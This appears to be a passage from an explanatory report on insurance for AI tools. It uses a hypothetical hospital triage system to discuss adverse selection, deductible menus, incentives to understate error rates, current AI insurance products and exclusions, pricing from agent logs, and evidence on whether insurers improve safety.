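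Nobody can learn an individual tool's error rate from its premium if the insurer charges the same for every product of that type. Suppose half of all triage tools have an error rate of 1% and half have 2%. With full cover and no margins, the insurer would need €9 million from each. A company with a 1% rate expects to owe only €6 million, so it may decide not to insure. If all such companies leave, the premium has to rise to €12 million. Xu and colleagues also found, in a simulated market, that low-risk customers left and the flat premium rose towards the cost of insuring the riskiest ones.

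Experience rating ties each tool's premium to its own record, although it also gives companies a reason to suppress reports of errors. Insurers combine the customer's record with the average for similar customers, and give the record more weight as it gets longer. Suppose triage tools average a 2% error rate, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point between tools. If a clinic counts five errors in 500 cases, its observed rate is 1%, but the standard formula would base its premium on a rate of about 1.6%. A hospital with 1,000 errors in 100,000 cases would pay for a rate of almost exactly 1%. The hospital's premium is therefore a good guide to its tool's error rate, while the clinic's still mostly reflects the industry average.

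### Choosing a deductible

Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that customers can reveal their risk by choosing between insurance policies. Suppose the insurer can't tell which companies have a 1% error rate and which have 2%, and offers both of these policies to each company:

| Policy | Premium | Deductible per error | Company's average cost at a 1% rate | Company's average cost at a 2% rate |
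|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cover | €12 million | €0 | €12 million | €12 million |
| Partial cover | €7.5 million | €3,000 | €10.5 million | €13.5 million |

The more accurate company saves money by choosing partial cover, and the less accurate one by choosing full cover. The quadratic schedule works similarly, because a company that expects few errors accepts a higher price for each error.

Competition can undermine this menu. The insurer pays out only €3 million for the company with the 1% rate, so a rival could offer it the same policy for little more than that. But at a premium of €3 million, partial cover would cost the company with the 2% rate €9 million instead of €12 million. That company would switch too, and the rival would lose money.

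Rothschild and Stiglitz's solution depends on customers disliking risk. The insurer raises the deductible until the less accurate company would rather pay €12 million for full protection. Suppose that company would pay €2 million a year to remove the uncertainty in an uninsured bill, and that this amount is proportional to the square of the share of the bill it keeps. The deductible then has to be about €4,750 per error, with a premium of €1.25 million. The more accurate company can reveal its accuracy by choosing this policy, but it has to pay almost four fifths of the cost of each error itself.

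If few companies have bad tools, there may be no stable menu of policies, because a rival can always design a policy that attracts the best customers. A company's choice of deductible also depends on its wealth. A large supplier with a mediocre tool may choose a high deductible because it can afford a bad year, while a start-up with an excellent tool may need full cover.

### Full cover at a flat premium

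Insurance can also undo the incentives in the hospital's own schedule. Suppose the true error rate is 2% and the insurer covers every payment for an error at a flat premium of €12 million, while the company still pays the hospital's fee per case.

| Claimed error rate | Company's fees | Company's total, with the premium | Insurer's payments for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | €4 million | €16 million | €12 million |
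| 1% | €1 million | €13 million | €16 million |
| 0% | €0 | €12 million | €20 million |

The company saves €4 million by claiming that its tool never makes a harmful error, and the insurer pays an extra €8 million. The company also has no financial reason to prevent errors. It drops the €2 million chest-pain check, because the insurer would get all the savings from the 500 errors the check would prevent.

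With a deductible of €1,000 per error, the company would owe the same amount for each error whether it claimed a rate of 2% or zero, so it would still choose the claim with the lowest fee, whether or not it was true. Having the company pay a percentage of each error payment works slightly better. Under the quadratic schedule, a company that pays half of each error payment does best by claiming half its true rate, here 1% instead of 2%. The insurer can restore honesty by covering the same share of the fees as of the error payments. If it covers half of both, the company pays half the total bill and the honest claim is again the cheapest, although lying costs only half as much as before.

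The insurer can also restore the company's incentive to report honestly by matching the premium to the risk. If the insurer knows that the true error rate is 2%, it will charge at least €20 million to cover a company that has claimed a rate of zero. The company would pay less by claiming 2%, because the €12 million premium and €4 million in fees total €16 million. Amir, Chriki and Omer (2024), in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, propose that premiums and deductibles for AI legal advice tools depend on how well the tools perform. Such premiums only work if the insurer can measure performance.

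Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, examines how much a promise reveals when an insurer stands behind it. In his model, professionals promise to pay for AI errors that their staff fail to catch, and an audit by the insurer may reveal how good the staff are. The informative part of the promise is at most

W + (1 + λ)qK,

where W is the professional's own capital, K is the insurer's capacity, λ is the insurer's markup and q is the chance that the audit reveals the truth. Suppose the triage company has €3 million, the insurer provides €25 million and the markup is 20%. Without an audit, only €3 million of the promise is informative. If the audit reveals the truth half the time, the figure rises to €18 million. A large policy from an insurer that never tests the tool therefore tells the hospital nothing more about it. Bauer also finds that if clients learn enough of what the audit found,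 they no longer need the promise as a signal. The hospital may learn more from the insurer's audit report than from its policy.

### What insurers sell today

Munich Re, the German reinsurer, has insured AI performance since 2018. Its cover can pay for each error or only when an error rate crosses an agreed threshold, according to Risk & Insurance's *6 Questions for Munich Re's Michael Berger*. Munich Re's *aiSelf* describes a policy for a bank that replaces its property valuers with AI. That policy pays if the AI makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. On those terms, a triage policy would not pay if the AI missed a heart attack that any nurse would also have missed, even if the company owed the hospital €6,000 for the error.

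Before offering cover, Munich Re both reviews how the company develops its model and estimates future failures from the model's past performance. Munich Re states that the premium depends on the model's quality and stability. The Royal Gazette reports that Mosaic, Munich Re's partner in the €15 million policy, also requires records comparing past predictions with real outcomes. A company with a new triage tool may have no such records.

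Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* calls for a single specified task and tests on representative inputs. If the tool depends on another developer's model and that model gets worse, Munich Re may pause the cover, change the guaranteed threshold or charge more. The hospital could therefore lose its protection just as errors increase. The hospital's contract should require the company to report any pause and either stop using the tool or provide other security.

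Armilla sells policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. When it launched its cover in 2025, a single mistake was not enough for a payment. Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* gives the example of a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. A trigger that depends on such a decline can miss a false claim about the error rate. If the company promised the hospital a 1% error rate but the triage tool has had a 2% rate since its first day, the tool's performance has not declined. The hospital should check that the policy uses the claimed rate as its baseline.

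In January 2026 Armilla raised its limit to $25 million per organisation and broadened the policy to cover wrong decisions by AI agents, data leaks and some regulatory fines (Armilla, 2026). Each policy comes with an independent certification of the system.

Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC raised $15 million in 2025 to build insurance, audits and certification for AI agents. The company says its policies cover losses of up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. The software company ElevenLabs put its voice agents through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories to get insurance for their actions. AIUC's certification standard also requires agents to reach set scores on new performance tests every quarter.

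### Exclusions and missing loss records

Many businesses have never bought a separate AI policy because their ordinary insurance didn't mention AI and so might cover its mistakes. Since January 2026, however, insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies by using standard forms from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy wording for American insurers. Trout and colleagues report that W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions, and that regulators have approved over 80% of such forms.

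These approvals don't show how many customers have lost cover. S&P Global reports that AIG also asked for permission to limit its AI liability, but *The coverage gap* reports that AIG told the Illinois regulator it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions immediately. Even a policy without an exclusion may pay for only about four triage errors because, according to a broker cited by Tech Monitor, a typical $5 million policy might allocate only $25,000 to AI liabilities.

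The standard exclusion defines generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create "content or responses". A triage tool that writes a short explanation for each ranking would probably meet that definition. A tool that only produces a number might not, but the company would not want to settle that question in court after a patient's death.

Separate AI policies can have exclusions too. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model, because those failures could affect many customers at once. If the triage company licenses its model, this exclusion could remove most of the cover it needs. The company and its insurer would also have to establish whether the model or the company's own software caused each error, which Trout and colleagues say is often impossible without proper technical logs.

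Insurers are cautious partly because they have few past claims to learn from. Munich Re's *Mind the Gap* counted 137 AI lawsuits by February 2024, but most were unresolved, so it could not estimate typical damages. Trout and colleagues still described data on incident costs as scarce in 2026, and they expect old data to lose its value quickly as AI systems change. Mosaic's head of AI underwriting says performance policies of this type do have a claims history, because Munich Re has sold them since 2018. Berger, of Munich Re, attributes the losses the company has seen to chance or changes in the data, not to mistakes by customers' data scientists. Much of this experience comes from older kinds of models with narrow tasks, such as detecting fraud.

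If a triage tool makes 2,000 errors a year and independent reviewers count them, an insurer can collect a useful loss history within months. For rare disasters, it might wait decades to see enough cases to set a price.

### Pricing from behaviour logs

Xu and colleagues propose pricing insurance for AI agents from logs of what the agents do. An agent that deletes records or moves money can cause far more direct damage than one that only reads files. Their method scores each logged action for features such as whether it can be reversed and how much it could affect. It then combines these scores with the value of the customer's assets and the terms of the policy to estimate the insurer's loss.

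The test used a synthetic portfolio of 25,000 tasks. When every customer of a product paid the same price, that price differed from the expected loss by an average of about $17,700 per task. Pricing from logs reduced the average difference to $569. Under flat pricing, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial customers underpaid by up to $55,000.

These results are less impressive than they look. The method was likely to match the expected losses closely, because fixed rules produced those losses from the same logs and customer details that the method used to set prices. An expert review accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which suggests that the rules are reasonable but doesn't show that real claims would match them. Xu and colleagues say the results support comparisons between pricing methods rather than actual premiums.

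Another test used 1,000 logs from real coding agents, although the customers and losses were still constructed. The prices were calibrated without one type of customer and then tested on that type. For coding customers, the average pricing error fell from $4,067 to $271. For financial customers, it fell only from $6,080 to $1,890, based on just 41 cases. In a separate test on 5,000 real coding logs, the risk score predicted failure only modestly well. Given one failed task and one successful one, it rated the failed task as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

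Logs would be even less informative for triage, because every log would show the tool ranking a patient, and a wrong ranking looks as routine as a right one. The insurer could use the logs to count cases and notice changes in the mix of patients, but it would still need reviewers to find out who was harmed.

### Do insurers make their customers safer?

An insurer that pays for errors has a reason to prevent them. With a €1,000 deductible, the chest-pain check would save the insurer €2.5 million a year and the company another €500,000. The insurer could require the check and cut the premium by €2 million to cover the cost of the check, and both the insurer and the company would be better off.

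The best evidence that insurers do this comes from underground petrol tanks in the United States. Owners must show they can pay for leaks, and many states set up public funds that charged careful and careless owners much the same. Michigan's fund ran out of money in 1995, so owners turned to private insurers, whose premiums depended on the condition of the tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found that the change reduced leaks by more than 20%, or over 3,000 leaks in eight years, mainly because owners closed or replaced tanks likely to leak. In related work, Yin, Alexander Pfaff and Kunreuther argued that compulsory insurance can succeed where fines and safety rules fail, since small firms can escape fines through bankruptcy and inspectors can't visit every site.

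Tanks are easier to insure than AI tools. An insurer can check a tank's age and material, and neither changes much in a year, but the risk from an AI tool can change with the next update.

Cyber insurance is a closer comparison, but the evidence is weaker. Trout and colleagues point out that the best-performing quarter of large American cyber insurers consistently pay out a much smaller share of their premiums than the market as a whole. The gap between the best and worst quarters grew from 53 to 74 percentage points in 2020, when ransomware attacks surged. They conclude that better insurers reduce their customers' losses. Some probably do, but an insurer can also lower its payout share by choosing safer customers, charging more or rejecting more claims. Trout and colleagues also cite a German survey in which insured firms' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250%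 across the economy. The insured firms may have been more careful to begin with.

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more sceptical, arguing in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often lack the information or the incentive to make their customers safer. Suppose an insurer spends €1 million to discover that the chest-pain check works. Rival insurers can then recommend the check without paying for the research, and the insured company can take its improved record to a cheaper insurer the following year. Insurers often find it easier to exclude a risk or charge more for it than to reduce it, as the new AI exclusions illustrate.

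The two positions are compatible. Insurers can improve safety when they can see which customers are risky and charge them more, as they could with petrol tanks. They are less likely to improve it when they rely on questionnaires. A hospital can make improvement more likely by giving insurers the results of its sealed audits and encouraging policies that last several years, so that an insurer has time to profit from the precautions it recommends.

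Insurance may also change how many organisations use AI. Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, simulated 300 firms and found that 84% used AI by the end when insurance was available, compared with 75% without it, and that fewer went bankrupt. The simulation held moral hazard and adverse selection constant, so it could not show whether insured firms would become careless. If another hospital adopts the triage tool because insurance is available, its patients will benefit only if the tool makes fewer harmful errors than the nurses it replaces.
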